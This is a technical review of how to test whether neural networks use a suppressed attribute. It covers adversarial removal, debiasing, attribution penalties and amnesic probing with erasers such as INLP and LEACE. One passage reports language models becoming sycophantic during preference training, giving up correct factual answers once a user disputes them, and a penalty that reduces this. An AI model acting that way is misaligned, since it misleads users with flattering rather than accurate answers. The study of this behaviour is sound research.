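Even an optimal adversary's accuracy may not distinguish a clean encoder from one that depends on the attribute. Kumar and colleagues prove this for a simple case in which some input features encode the task label and others encode the attribute. A trainable linear layer mixes these features, and the readout and the adversary are both linear classifiers applied to its output. Under their conditions, there is an encoder that depends on the attribute, gives the adversary exactly the same accuracy as a clean encoder, and separates the task labels by a wider margin.

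Four people are enough to illustrate the theorem. Each has a task feature p and an attribute feature g, and the signs of these features give the task label and the attribute:

| Person | p | g | Clean encoder: p | Mixed encoder: (p + 0.5g)/1.118 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.34 |
| B | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1.34 |
| C | 3 | −1 | 3 | 2.24 |
| D | −3 | 1 | −3 | −2.24 |

Dividing by 1.118 keeps the two encoders on the same scale. In both columns, the sign matches the task label for all four people but the attribute for only two, so an adversary that uses only the sign predicts the attribute at chance. Changing the adversary's cut-off would not help it distinguish the encoders, because both put the four people in the same order. But the smallest distance from zero is 1 for the clean encoder and 1.34 for the mixed one. A loss that rewards a wide margin is therefore lower for the mixed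 encoder, whose output changes when g alone changes.

The advantage comes from A and B, the two people closest to the boundary, whose attribute agrees with their task label. Kumar and colleagues show that under further conditions of this kind, the mixed encoder also does better on the full adversarial loss, including the adversary's term. The theorem assumes fixed input features and a margin-based loss, so they tested whether the failure also occurs in ordinary networks.

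For this they needed a measure of use, and they proposed the spuriousness score. It looks at the minority groups, the examples in which the usual correlation between attribute and label is reversed. If a model's accuracy on these groups is A, and that of a clean model is A*, the score is

ψ = |1 − A/A*|.

The clean model is trained on examples that all have the same attribute value, so the attribute can't help it. If the clean model has 80% accuracy, a model with 60% gets a score of 0.25. The score is indirect, since a model might do badly on the minority groups for other reasons. On synthetic text, where the team could change the attribute and directly measure how much the prediction changed, the score had a correlation of 0.83 with that change.

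The first real dataset was MultiNLI, also used in the negation-word experiment described earlier, where words such as "nobody" and "never" are more common in contradictions. Adversarial training lowered the spuriousness score at every correlation strength tested, but left it well above zero. Probe accuracy could not have shown this, because it had already fallen to the correlation floor. On two Twitter datasets, with gender and race as the attributes, adversarial training did not significantly change the score.

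Adversarial training can also make a model rely on a spurious feature it did not use before. In the synthetic task, a model had to detect number words in sentences whose length correlated with the label. Its spuriousness score was zero after ordinary training but positive after adversarial training. Kumar and colleagues then started from a clean MultiNLI classifier, and its score rose once adversarial training began.

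### Does a leak mean that the network uses the attribute?

Elazar and Goldberg treat every leak as a failure because they define a fair classifier as one that is blind to the attribute. They prove that if the attribute is guarded, the classifier satisfies several forms of group fairness on their balanced data, including equal rates of positive predictions. They also infer that classifiers whose activations leak an attribute probably condition on it. Kumar and colleagues reply that an attribute can be present in the activations without the model using it.

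Kumar and colleagues are right about the logic, as the two toy networks with identical activations showed. But in their own experiments, adversarially trained networks often did rely on the attribute when it correlated with the label, so the results aren't evidence that leaks are usually harmless. Elazar and Goldberg's conclusion may therefore be true of many classifiers, even though their evidence can't establish it.

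Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues (2026), in *FairSplit*, prove a theorem that shows what information in the activations does imply about the output. Take a linear readout with K outputs that receives d features, and let B be its largest weight in absolute value. The gap between any two groups' average outputs is then at most

cB√(Kd) · √HSIC,

where c depends on the number and size of the groups, and HSIC, in the version used here, measures linear dependence between the features and the attribute. If that dependence is zero, the groups have the same average output. If it is large, the limit is loose and the actual gap could be anything below it. The toy network with readout h₁ − h₂ has strong dependence and no gap at all. The theorem concerns averages, so it doesn't rule out effects on individuals that cancel within a group.

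Some methods tolerate sensitive information in the representation and separately try to limit how much the classifier uses it. *FairNVT* (2026), on fair image classification, reports that sensitive information remains in the embedding after the method adds noise to it. A second loss discourages the classifier from relying on what remains. A probe alone is not enough to evaluate such a method, because it tests whether the information can be decoded, not whether the classifier relies on it.

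For privacy, however, the leak itself is harmful. Anyone who obtains stored activations can train a new readout to recover the attribute, even if the original readout ignored it. Liu and colleagues describe systems that restrict access to medical notes but keep vectors computed from them for search or monitoring. The right test for such systems is a strong probe on the exact vectors that others can see.

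Chen and colleagues protect data without an adversary. Their method replaces each example with another real one, chosen at random with learned probabilities. On face images, a new classifier scored 4.9% for gender, compared with 83.0 to 99.9% for the adversarial methods. The method also lost some other information, such as whether the face looked young.

### Debiased predictions and more readable shortcuts

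Many debiasing methods make no attempt to clear the encoder, and they can leave a shortcut easier to read than before. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, studied methods that first train a weak model to capture the shortcut. The main model then gives less weight to examples that the weak model already gets right. In one version, debiased focal loss, the loss on each example is

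−(1 − p_b)^γ log p_m,

where p_b and p_m are the probabilities that the weak and main models assign to the correct label. If the weak model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, the example's weight is 0.1 when γ = 1 and 0.0001 when γ = 4.

One of the shortcuts was word overlap. Models often predict that one sentence entails another when the first contains all the words of the second, although "the nurse thanked the pilot" does not entail "the pilot thanked the nurse". Mendelson and Belinkov tested whether a linear probe could detect such overlap from BERT's activations, measuring both its accuracy and how easily it learned. To measure ease of learning, they trained the probe on a small portion of the data, used it to predict the labels of the next portion, added that portion to the training set and repeated the process. Encoding a label takes more bits when the probe gave the correct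 answer a lower probability. The *compression* is the number of bits needed with pure guessing divided by the total number needed with the probe. A thousand balanced yes-or-no labels take 1,000 bits with guessing, so a compression of 4 means they took 250 with the probe.

On MultiNLI, compression for word overlap was 1.4 in a network with random weights, 1.9 after pretraining and 3.2 after ordinary fine-tuning. In the debiased models it ranged from 3.6 to 4.9. The model at 4.9 was 74.0% accurate on challenge examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, compared with 38.9% for the ordinarily fine-tuned model. Its predictions depended less on overlap even though overlap was easier to decode from its activations. Raising γ from 1 to 4 increased compression further.

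Robustness and readability are less firmly linked than the title suggests. The correlation between them was positive in six of seven combinations of dataset and shortcut, ranging from 0.289 to 0.757, and was −0.257 in the seventh. Each figure comes from only six to eight models, too few for any of the correlations to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Some individual methods were also exceptions. On another dataset, SNLI, one method lowered compression for overlap from 4.6 to 4.2 but raised accuracy on the challenge examples from 48.4% to 62.0%.

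The increase may occur because a network needs to detect a shortcut to correct for it, much as the toy network needs a copy of s to subtract. Mendelson and Belinkov did not test this, but they found that debiasing made little difference to how easily linguistic properties in general could be extracted. Their methods, like an attribution penalty, act on the model's output and do not reward the encoder for dropping the shortcut, so they can succeed even when the shortcut becomes easier to decode.

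## What an attribution penalty leaves behind

The debiasing methods above act on a shortcut only indirectly, by changing how much each training example counts, whereas an attribution penalty directly penalizes the output's sensitivity to the unwanted feature. How much of the feature remains in the hidden layers depends on how the loss measures sensitivity and on which parts of the network are trained.

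### From masked inputs to hidden directions

In the original penalty of Ross and colleagues, the annotator's marks form a mask m for each training example x, with a 1 for each irrelevant feature, such as a background pixel, and a 0 for each relevant one. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* writes the loss as

ℓ(f(x), y) + λ‖m ⊙ ∇ₓf(x)‖² + β‖θ‖²,

where ℓ is the task loss, f is the whole network, θ is its weights and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The second term is the sum of the squared gradients at the irrelevant features. The third is weight decay. The same paper argues that the penalty depends on it heavily, because a smoother network partly makes up for the gradient being only a local measure. But heavy weight decay also makes the relevant features harder to learn.

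A mask suits a background, which occupies particular pixels, but a patient's sex has no single place in an X-ray. The hidden-layer version therefore replaces the mask with v, the direction in which the activation moves as the attribute changes. Its simplest form is

E[(∇c(h) · v)²],

the squared product of the readout gradient and the concept direction, averaged over the training data. Fel and colleagues estimate v as the difference-of-means direction, scaled to length 1.

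The effect of an attribution penalty depends on whether it differentiates the model's output or the task loss. Fel and colleagues show that, with a linear readout and squared error, a penalty on the gradient of the task loss is proportional to the task error times (w·v)², where w is the readout's weights. This penalty is therefore zero whenever the model fits the training data perfectly, even if the model relies only on the shortcut.

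### Why the encoder can keep the feature

The linear network used earlier, with h = Wx and ŷ = w·h, shows what the input penalty does to an encoder. Let u be the column of W that carries the attribute s into the activation. The output's gradient at s is w·u, so the penalty is λ(w·u)², and a training step on it changes u by

−2ηλ(w·u)w.

As in ordinary training, u changes only in the direction parallel to w, but the change stops once u is perpendicular to w. If w = (1, 0) and u = (3, 1), training with w held fixed shrinks the first entry of u to zero and leaves the second at 1. The output then no longer depends on s, but the second hidden unit still does. In a real network, the readout weights w also change, and they can satisfy the penalty by themselves by becoming perpendicular to u.

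The hidden-layer penalty puts even less pressure on this encoder. For a linear readout, the penalty is (w·v)², which doesn't contain W if v stays fixed, so it trains only the readout. A ReLU readout also passes no signal back to the encoder, because its gradient depends on the activation only through which units are on, and a small change in the activation usually switches none of them. The readout in the Waterbirds experiment with a trainable encoder used GELU units, whose slope changes smoothly, so some signal could reach the encoder.

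### Waterbirds with a frozen and a trainable encoder

The Waterbirds training labels gave no reason to prefer the bird to the background, so Fel and colleagues supplied the missing information with 128 images, a pair for each of 64 birds showing it over both backgrounds. They averaged the differences within the pairs to get the background direction, which didn't require the bird labels.

They first froze DINOv2 and trained only the readout. Each of the seven penalties they tried brought worst-group accuracy above 94%. The background detector necessarily kept its original score because the activations had not changed.

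They then trained the whole network. An encoder may also respond to a penalty by shifting the feature to another direction, so they recomputed v every 100 steps. With the penalty on the last hidden layer, this produced the results given at the start of the report, with worst-group accuracy of at least 93%. The three penalties that left the background readable were Gradient, SmoothGrad and Noise. The most accurate penalties pushed the original detector towards chance, and a new nonlinear probe failed as well, so the information had probably left the layer instead of changing form within it.

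When the team penalised the ninth block instead, worst-group accuracy was usually lower (85.9 to 93.8%), and the original detector still scored between 0.98 and 1.0 under every penalty.

The test images showed each bird over both backgrounds, so a network that still depended mainly on the background would have misclassified many of them. The networks were 93% accurate, and some of the remaining errors may come from the background. But we can infer little about how often these networks go wrong from a probe's near-perfect accuracy at decoding the background.

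### Why the formula matters

The seven penalties measure sensitivity in different ways. For a linear readout on fixed activations centred on zero, however, Fel and colleagues prove that each one equals k(w·v)², and only the factor k differs:

| Penalty | How it scores one activation | Factor k |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Slope of the output along v | 1 |
| SmoothGrad | The same slope, averaged over noisy copies of the activation | 1 |
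| Noise | Change in the output after adding a random amount along v | Variance of the noise |
| Gradient × Input | Slope times the activation's coordinate along v | Average of (h·v)² |
| Integrated Gradients | Coordinate times the average slope between zero and its present value | Average of (h·v)² |
| Deletion | Change in the output after setting the coordinate to zero | Average of (h·v)² |
| Shuffle | Change in the output after swapping in another example's coordinate | Twice the variance of h·v |

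With a frozen encoder, k is a fixed positive number, so all seven penalties favour the same readouts. Training the encoder can reduce k for the penalties in the last four rows by changing the activations, but not for those in the first three. The first three are the penalties that left the background readable at the last layer.

With Gradient × Input, if w·v is 2 and the coordinate h·v is either 3 or −3, the attribution is 6 or −6, and the penalty, its square, is 36. Training can bring the penalty to zero by rotating the readout until w·v = 0, or it can shrink the coordinate. At ±0.03 the penalty is only 0.0036, although the readout's weight along v is still 2.

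A probe can still read an attribute after its coordinate shrinks, because the probe can multiply a small number by a large weight. The attribute becomes hard to read once its effect is small compared with the activation's other variation. Something like this seems to have happened on Waterbirds. With the Gradient × Input penalty at the last layer, the average activations for land and water backgrounds merged within each class of bird, while with the plain Gradient penalty they moved but stayed apart.

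Fel and colleagues tested this explanation by scaling the part of the training signal that reaches the encoder through h·v by a factor ρ, where 0 blocks the signal and 1 gives the usual penalty. At small values of ρ, the background stayed as readable as after ordinary training. Above a critical value, the original detector abruptly stopped being able to read it, and this value was lower when the penalty had more weight in the loss. This is good evidence that the signal through the activation causes the drop in readability. Blocking that signal therefore lets designers suppress the use of a feature and still monitor it. At block 9, however, Gradient × Input left the background readable even when the signal wasn't blocked, so a formula that contains the activation makes forgetting possible but doesn't guarantee it.

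### Choosing the direction to penalise

Penalising the wrong direction can leave a model's reliance on the attribute untouched. The two toy networks from the start of the report share the encoder h = (a + s, s), and the best probe for the attribute s has direction (0, 1). If a designer penalises that direction, the network with readout weights (1, 0) has a penalty of zero, even though its output, a + s, depends on s. The penalty is 1 for the network with readout weights (1, −1), which outputs a alone. Along the difference-of-means direction, (1, 1)/√2, the penalties are ½ and 0, so only the network that uses s is penalised.

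The choice of direction made a large difference on Waterbirds. With DINOv2 frozen and Gradient × Input as the penalty, worst-group accuracy was about 90% with the difference-of-means direction and about 80% with the direction of a logistic-regression probe. A direction chosen only to predict the background as well as possible did worst, at 61 to 63%. The probe is a good detector partly because it avoids directions in which the activation varies for other reasons, but the readout may be using those directions.

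### Chest drains and sycophantic answers

Fel and colleagues also tried the penalty on a medical shortcut. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, which is visible on an X-ray, so a classifier can detect the treatment instead of the disease. The team trained a linear readout on a frozen encoder, RAD-DINO, using 576 X-rays showing both a collapsed lung and a drain, and 576 showing neither. Its worst-group accuracy was 33.3%, compared with 56.0% for a readout trained on balanced data.

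Penalising the drain direction closed most of that gap. In another version, the team had a language model pick out suspicious image features without any drain labels, then penalised several directions at once. Some of these readouts matched or beat the one trained on balanced data. Each test group had only 25 patients, so one patient changes a group's accuracy by four percentage points, and small differences between methods mean little. Training never changed the encoder, though, so any probe for drains is certain to score exactly the same before and after the penalty.

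The team's experiments on language models also changed the encoder. The team measured sycophancy as how often a model changes its answer to a factual question after the user disputes it. OLMo 3, an open language model, becomes more sycophantic during direct preference optimisation, a training stage that teaches it to prefer one reply in each pair over the other. A language-model judge rated fewer than 1% of the training pairs as sycophantic, and filtering the data hardly helped.

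A Gradient × Input penalty on the model's preference between the two replies worked much better. It kept sycophancy near its level before this stage and preserved the stage's gains on six benchmarks. The result held for models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. Other penalties did not work here, including Noise and Shuffle, which had both done well on Waterbirds.

During training of the 7-billion-parameter model, the AUROC of the original sycophancy direction fell from 0.981 to 0.931, while a freshly trained linear probe kept a perfect score throughout. The test was easy, however. The replies came from five templates for giving in, such as apologising for the mistake, and five for standing firm, so a classifier that saw only the words could separate them too. The probe shows that the model still represents the wording of a concession, which it presumably needs for ordinary language processing.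 It is weaker evidence that the model represents its own tendency to concede.

To find where the network had changed, the team copied blocks of the penalised model into a model trained without the penalty. Five consecutive blocks ending at or just after the penalised layer recovered up to 76% of the reduction in sycophancy. Single blocks after that layer recovered none of it. Much of the change was therefore in the encoder, even though sycophancy remained linearly decodable from its output.

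### When training improves only the measurement

A low penalty can also be misleading, because training may change the attributions without changing what the network relies on. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, tested this on classifiers of sentiment in film reviews. Their loss rewarded attributions that matched the words human annotators had marked as relevant, rather than penalising attribution to irrelevant words.

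In one version, the attribution was the attention that the network's top layer gave each word. Guiding this attention raised its agreement with the marked words from an AUC of 35.6 to 78.6, where 100 is perfect. Scores from other attribution methods changed much less for the same networks. ALTI, which tracks how words' representations mix across all the layers, rose from 59.0 to 64.5. DecompX, which divides the prediction into a contribution from each word, went from 58.5 to 58.4. Attention matched the marked words better only in the top layer, so the networks could satisfy the loss there and still use other words through the lower layers.

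These networks classified reviews from other sources slightly better, but this does not prove that they were relying on the right words. On one set of film reviews, the average F1 score rose from 91.0 to 93.1, partly because fewer training runs had very poor results.

The effect of guiding an attribution that covers all the layers carried over to other attribution methods only when the team forced the explanation loss close to its minimum. When they guided attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of successive layers, the score for a version of DecompX that leaves out the final classifier rose from 57.5 to 81.3. However, classification F1 fell from 93.0 to 90.8 on the original task's validation data, and it also fell on all four datasets from other sources.

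No attribution method directly measures what a network uses, so Ferreira and colleagues can't be certain which words their networks relied on. But their results are a strong reason to check a penalised model with something other than the attribution in its loss. The Waterbirds test did this by changing the background and looking at the predictions.

Penalties on hidden directions can also fail when there is too little data. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested RR-ClArC, a 2024 penalty that squares the product of the readout gradient and the attribute's direction. Most of their tests used only 800 training and 200 validation images. The smallest groups had eight images for training and two for validation.

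Under these conditions, RR-ClArC raised the average accuracy across groups in eight of nine tests. The gains ranged from 1.8 percentage points, on a hair-colour task with gender as the shortcut, to 28.5 points, on synthetic squares with background brightness as the shortcut. In the ninth test, on tissue images from two hospitals, accuracy fell slightly.

Small changes to the penalty's settings could alter the results drastically, and settings that worked on one dataset could fail on another. On images of ovarian follicles, the penalty raised accuracy from 72.5% to 79.8% with true attribute labels but lowered it to 68.8% with labels from an automated method. Because some groups had only two validation images, Delzer and Bender often had little basis for choosing between good and bad versions of a model. An auditor therefore can't assume that a penalty worked just because the model's designers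 used one.

### A new readout can bring the feature back

The readout determines which encoded features affect the output, and retraining it alone can correct a shortcut. Polina Kirichenko and colleagues proposed this in 2022 as deep feature reweighting. They take a network trained on biased data and retrain only the final layer on a smaller dataset with equal numbers from every group. Delzer and Bender explain that the method assumes the encoder has learned the right features despite the bias, and that the final layer gives too much weight to the shortcut. In one of the original experiments, a balanced set a quarter the size of the training set was enough to match leading methods that retrain the whole network.

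The method did less well in most of Delzer and Bender's tests. On one version of the synthetic squares, average group accuracy rose only from 51.1% to 52.1%. But they retrained the final layer on eight images per group from the original training data. In most cases the network already classified these images perfectly, so the loss was close to zero and the weights hardly changed. For the follicle images, they retrained on 93 per group, the network still made errors on them, and accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.7%. The weak results are therefore poor evidence that the encoders lacked the right features.

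Fel and colleagues trained two readouts for the class "chain saw" on the same frozen image encoder, using penalties to make one rely on the saw and the other on the wood around it. Covering the wood lowered the wood readout's score by about 75%, while covering the saw barely changed it. The saw readout's score fell by about 63% when they covered the saw and rose when they covered the wood. As with the two toy networks, no probe of the encoder could have predicted this difference, because both readouts share the same encoder.

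The same flexibility can undo a successful penalty. Take the toy encoder h = (a + s, s) with readout weights (1, −1), so that the output ignores s. Suppose someone discards this readout and trains a new linear one to predict a, using data in which a and s always agree. The activation is then (2, 1) when both are 1, and (−2, −1) when both are −1. Any weights with 2w₁ + w₂ = 1 fit the data perfectly, including the old ones, but nothing in the data favours the old ones. Gradient descent on the squared error, starting from zero, moves the weights only along (2, 1) and ends at (0.4, 0.2). For a general input, the new output is

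0.4(a + s) + 0.2s = 0.4a + 0.6s.

The output now depends more on the attribute than on the task signal. When a = 1 and s = −1, the output is −0.2, which has the wrong sign.

In the chest-drain experiment, a penalised readout largely avoided the shortcut, while a readout trained on the same frozen activations without the penalty had a worst-group accuracy of 33.3%. An attribution penalty therefore protects a particular pair of encoder and readout. A feature that is still encoded can affect the output again if another team reuses the encoder for a new task, or if the original team retrains the last layer on new data without the penalty.

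## Amnesic probing: erase the attribute and watch the behaviour

If a readout uses an attribute that a probe can find in its input, erasing the attribute from that input should change the output. Amnesic probing tests this on a trained network. Elazar and colleagues, who introduced the method, leave the weights unchanged and edit only the activations that pass from the encoder to the readout. They decided against adversarial removal because it retrains the encoder, and they wanted to explain the behaviour of the original network.

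The test has five steps:

1. Train a probe on the layer and check that it predicts the attribute above the baseline on held-out data.
2. Fit an eraser, a function that edits the activations so that probes can no longer predict the attribute.
3. Train a new probe on the edited activations and check that it fails.
4. Run the frozen readout on the edited activations.
5. Compare the output with the output on the original activations, and with the output after a control edit of the same size.

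Elazar and colleagues argue that if the probe in step 1 does no better than chance, the network cannot be using the information. The layer described earlier that holds only the product of s and a is a counterexample. No probe can recover s from it, yet flipping s reverses the output. In such a case the eraser has nothing to remove, so the test does not apply.

### Why step 3 needs a new probe

A common shortcut is to delete only the direction that the original probe uses. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) illustrates the problem using the example of a layer that stores a two-valued attribute y twice, so that h = (y, y). If the probe uses the first coordinate, deleting that coordinate leaves (0, y). The old probe then fails, but a new one can read y perfectly from the second coordinate. The output collapses if the readout uses the first coordinate and stays the same if it uses the second. Neither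 result shows what the readout would do without the attribute, because the layer still contains it.

Jiang found the same problem in small trained networks. On a task that involved tracking how deeply brackets are nested, deleting the probe's direction reduced the models' accuracy by nearly a third, but a new probe could still decode the depth as well as before. The formula for amnesic probing in *Understanding AI from the Inside* removes only one probe direction, so anyone who applies it just once could make this error.

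### Three erasers

Iterative nullspace projection, or INLP, deals with the problem by repetition. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, train a linear probe with weights w and remove the part of each activation that lies along w:

h′ = h − (w·h / ‖w‖²) w.

They then train another probe on the edited activations, remove its direction too, and continue until no new probe beats guessing the most common value. Each round removes one direction for a two-valued attribute and up to k directions for an attribute with k values. The algebra guarantees only that the probes trained so far have become useless, so each round tests whether a new one can still succeed. On word vectors with male or female associations, 35 rounds lowered a linear classifier's accuracy from 100% to 49.3%, but a nonlinear one still reached 85.0%.

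Mean projection needs no trained probe. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, take the difference-of-means direction, d = μ₊ − μ₋, and remove it in a single step:

h′ = h − (d·h / ‖d‖²) d.

Erasing an attribute with k values requires removing k − 1 directions. In their experiments, a single projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 10 to 15 rounds of INLP. However, a few extreme activations can pull a group's mean away from most of its members, and the projection may then remove a poorly chosen direction.

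After mean projection, the two groups have the same mean activation. *LEACE* (2023) proves that this is exactly the condition under which no linear probe can do better than a constant guess, for any convex loss, such as cross-entropy. With a convex loss, replacing a probe's predictions within a group with their average never increases the expected loss. For a linear probe, that average is its prediction at the group's mean. If all the groups share one mean, a constant prediction therefore does at least as well as the probe.

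LEACE, the eraser from the same paper, also makes the group means equal, but it moves the activations as little as possible in mean squared distance. Its general formula is

h′ = h − W⁺PW(h − μ),

where μ is the mean activation. The matrix W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, P picks out the directions in which the rescaled activations vary with the attribute, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. For a two-valued attribute and an invertible covariance matrix Σ, this simplifies to

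h′ = h − [dᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ) / dᵀΣ⁻¹d] d.

The fraction is a least-squares probe's estimate of the attribute, up to scale. LEACE therefore measures the attribute along the probe's direction and subtracts it along the difference-of-means direction. It removes one direction for a two-valued attribute and at most k − 1 directions for an attribute with k values.

He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that the guarantee holds only for the data used to fit the eraser. A fully trained linear probe on that data has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 by construction, so the check in step 3 needs held-out data.

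The two toy networks from the start of the report show how the erasers differ. Both have the encoder h = (a + s, s), but one has the readout h₁ − h₂, which doesn't depend on the attribute s, and the other has the readout h₁, which does.

| Eraser | Edited activation | Output of h₁ − h₂ | Output of h₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (a + s, s) | a | a + s |
| INLP, one round | (a + s, 0) | a + s | a + s |
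| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Mean projection | (a/2, −a/2) | a | a/2 |
| LEACE | (a, 0) | a | a |

LEACE gives the right result for both networks, since it leaves the output that ignored s unchanged and removes only s from the other. Mean projection also distinguishes the networks, but it halves the task signal in the output that used s, so it exaggerates the damage. One round of INLP gives the wrong result for both networks, although a new probe would show that a + s still predicts s. A second round deletes everything.

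### Two controls

Removing many directions from a layer can harm the output whatever those directions contain. Elazar and colleagues therefore repeat the test, removing the same number of random directions. If this does as much damage as erasing the attribute, the test gives no evidence that the readout uses the attribute. In the toy example, removing any two directions would empty the two-unit layer, so this control would show that the result of two INLP rounds is uninformative. *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (2026) uses the same control to check an eraser that deletes 50 directions from the activations behind a predictor of helpfulness.

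Even if erasure does more damage than random removal, it may have deleted other information that lay along the same directions. The second control restores the true attribute labels. Elazar and colleagues attach a vector of 32 numbers to each edited activation, with a different vector for each value of the attribute, and retrain the layer that follows. If performance recovers, the attribute labels are enough to make up for the loss.

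This control is lenient because the retrained layer can learn to use the labels in ways the original readout did not. When the team attached the labels to intact activations, performance on the main task rose three to four percentage points above the original. A full recovery should therefore reach that higher level, not just the original score.

### Grammar and word prediction in BERT

Elazar and colleagues applied the test to BERT's last hidden layer, with INLP as the eraser. The main task was to predict the word at each position in a sentence. In the first set of experiments the word itself was visible in the input, so accuracy before any erasure was about 94%. They erased six grammatical properties in turn:

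| Property | Probe accuracy (most common value) | Directions removed | Word prediction after erasure | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine tags | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse tags | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
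| End of phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Erasing coarse part-of-speech tags, such as noun and verb, cut word prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, far more than random removal did. Giving the labels back raised it to 97.3%. This is good evidence that the readout needs something closely tied to part of speech.

The start of a phrase was also easy to decode, but erasing it changed almost nothing. Because accuracy could stay the same while many individual predictions changed, the team also measured the shift in the probabilities of all possible words. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. After erasing phrase starts, the divergence was 0.01, the same as after random removal. After erasing coarse tags, it was 3.21, compared with 0.36 after random removal.

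The evidence on dependency labels, which describe a word's grammatical relation to another word, is much weaker. INLP removed 738 directions from a 768-dimensional layer, and removing random directions did almost as much damage. Giving the labels back restored accuracy to only 73.8%, and Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that the erasure also removed unrelated features.

They also report that probe accuracy did not correlate with importance. Across the six properties, its rank correlation with word prediction after erasure was 0.09, but with so few properties, a correlation would have had to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant. Raw probe accuracy is also a poor measure here because the baselines differ. Named entities have the highest probe accuracy, but the probe beats always guessing the most common value by only 7 points. If we rank the properties by their gain over that baseline,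 the correlation with the drop in word prediction is 0.77. This is also hard to interpret, because the properties whose erasure caused the largest drops also lost the most directions. The phrase markers are stronger evidence against inferring from a probe that the model uses a property.

An average drop can also hide large differences between groups of examples. In a second set of experiments, the team hid each word from BERT and had it predict the word from context. Erasing coarse tags lowered accuracy on nouns from 42.9% to 34.3%, but accuracy fell from 82.3% to 16.6% on determiners, such as "the", and from 78.0% to 4.3% on conjunctions. In some sentences, BERT replaced "and" with "rotate" and "of" with "say".

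### The same test with better erasers

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, reran the experiment for three of the properties with INLP, mean projection and LEACE. They also reported probe accuracy after each erasure, which the original tables had left out. For dependency labels, accuracy fell from 76.8% to 9.7% with INLP and to 14.3% with the other two. Always guessing the most common label would score 11.4%, so small traces remained on the test data after mean projection and LEACE.

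The next table gives word prediction after erasure, followed by word prediction after removing equally many random directions. Before erasure it was 94.1%.

| Property | INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 8.7%, random 4.7% | 79.5%, random 94.0% | 86.8%, random 93.7% |
| Fine tags | 14.6%, random 4.9% | 65.4%, random 93.9% | 71.0%, random 94.0% |
| Coarse tags | 73.0%, random 90.2% | 86.9%, random 94.1% | 90.2%, random 94.0% |

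For dependency labels, random removal did more damage than INLP, so the INLP test doesn't show whether the model uses them. This result was almost inevitable, because the control was a larger edit than the one it was meant to match. The control removed 779 random directions, enough to cover all 768 dimensions of the layer, so 4.7% is presumably the readout's score on an empty activation. INLP also nominally removed 779 directions, but many were redundant, and the number of independent directions in the activations fell by only 629.

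Mean projection and LEACE removed only 41 directions for the same property, one for each label. Removing 41 random directions lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point, so the number of directions removed doesn't explain the drops to 79.5% and 86.8%. Giving the labels back raised accuracy to 96.8% after mean projection and 96.6% after LEACE, compared with 87.1% after INLP. These figures come from a single run, though other runs gave similar results.

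The rerun confirms that the readout depends on these grammatical properties, but the size of the drop is a poor measure of how strongly it depends on them. Erasing coarse tags caused a drop of 32 points in the original experiment. In the rerun, the drop was 21 points with INLP, 7 with mean projection and 4 with LEACE. INLP overstates the effect when it removes unrelated information, and all three methods may understate it by leaving nonlinear traces of the tags.

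The layer where a property seems to matter most can also depend on the eraser. In another rerun, the *LEACE* paper erased part of speech from one layer of BERT at a time. INLP removed 360 dimensions over 20 rounds but still left part of speech readable, and its largest effect was at layer 6. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, had little effect before layer 8 and had its largest effect at layer 11.

### Applying the test to a suppressed attribute

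Grammar helps to predict words, so erasing it lowers accuracy. A suppressed attribute is often a misleading shortcut, and if a model relies on it, erasing it should improve predictions where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. On balanced data, these gains may nearly cancel the losses elsewhere, leaving overall accuracy almost unchanged. Better measures are how much each example's output changes, the gap between attribute groups, and the change in worst-group accuracy.

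An experiment in the *LEACE* paper used BERT's last layer to predict people's professions from short biographies. Erasing gender lowered accuracy only from 79.3% to 77.3%, but a measure of how differently the classifier recognised men and women in the same profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. The larger drop shows that the classifier had been relying on gender, or on something that varied with it.

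After the team retrained the classifier on the edited activations, accuracy rose to 78.1% and the gap between men and women went back up to 0.158. Retraining tests what a new readout could learn from the edited layer. The tester has to keep the existing readout frozen to find out what it uses, except when giving the labels back as a control.

The data used to fit the eraser should be balanced too. Suppose a layer holds nothing about the attribute beyond what the task label reveals, with mean activation m₁ for examples with label 1 and m₀ for the rest. If label 1 makes up a share π₊ of one attribute group and π₋ of the other, the groups' means differ by

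(π₊ − π₋)(m₁ − m₀).

The eraser has to remove m₁ − m₀ to make the group means equal, but that difference is the linear task signal. The output then changes even though the readout was using only the task label. He et al. prove a general version of this conflict and demonstrate it on chest X-rays, with a collapsed lung as the task label and a chest drain as the attribute. LEACE made the diagnosis harder to predict, but drains were still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis.

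Balancing the fitting data makes π₊ and π₋ equal, so the conflict disappears. If there are too few examples to balance the data, the tester can instead remove the attribute's differences within each task label. He et al. adapt LEACE to do this in one step, and Ravfogel et al. approximate it by training each INLP probe on examples from a single task class.

The same model trained without the suppression is a useful positive control. The ordinary Waterbirds model relies on the background, so erasing the background from its last layer should change many of its predictions. If few change, the test is too insensitive, and a similar result on the penalised model would not show that it ignores the background.

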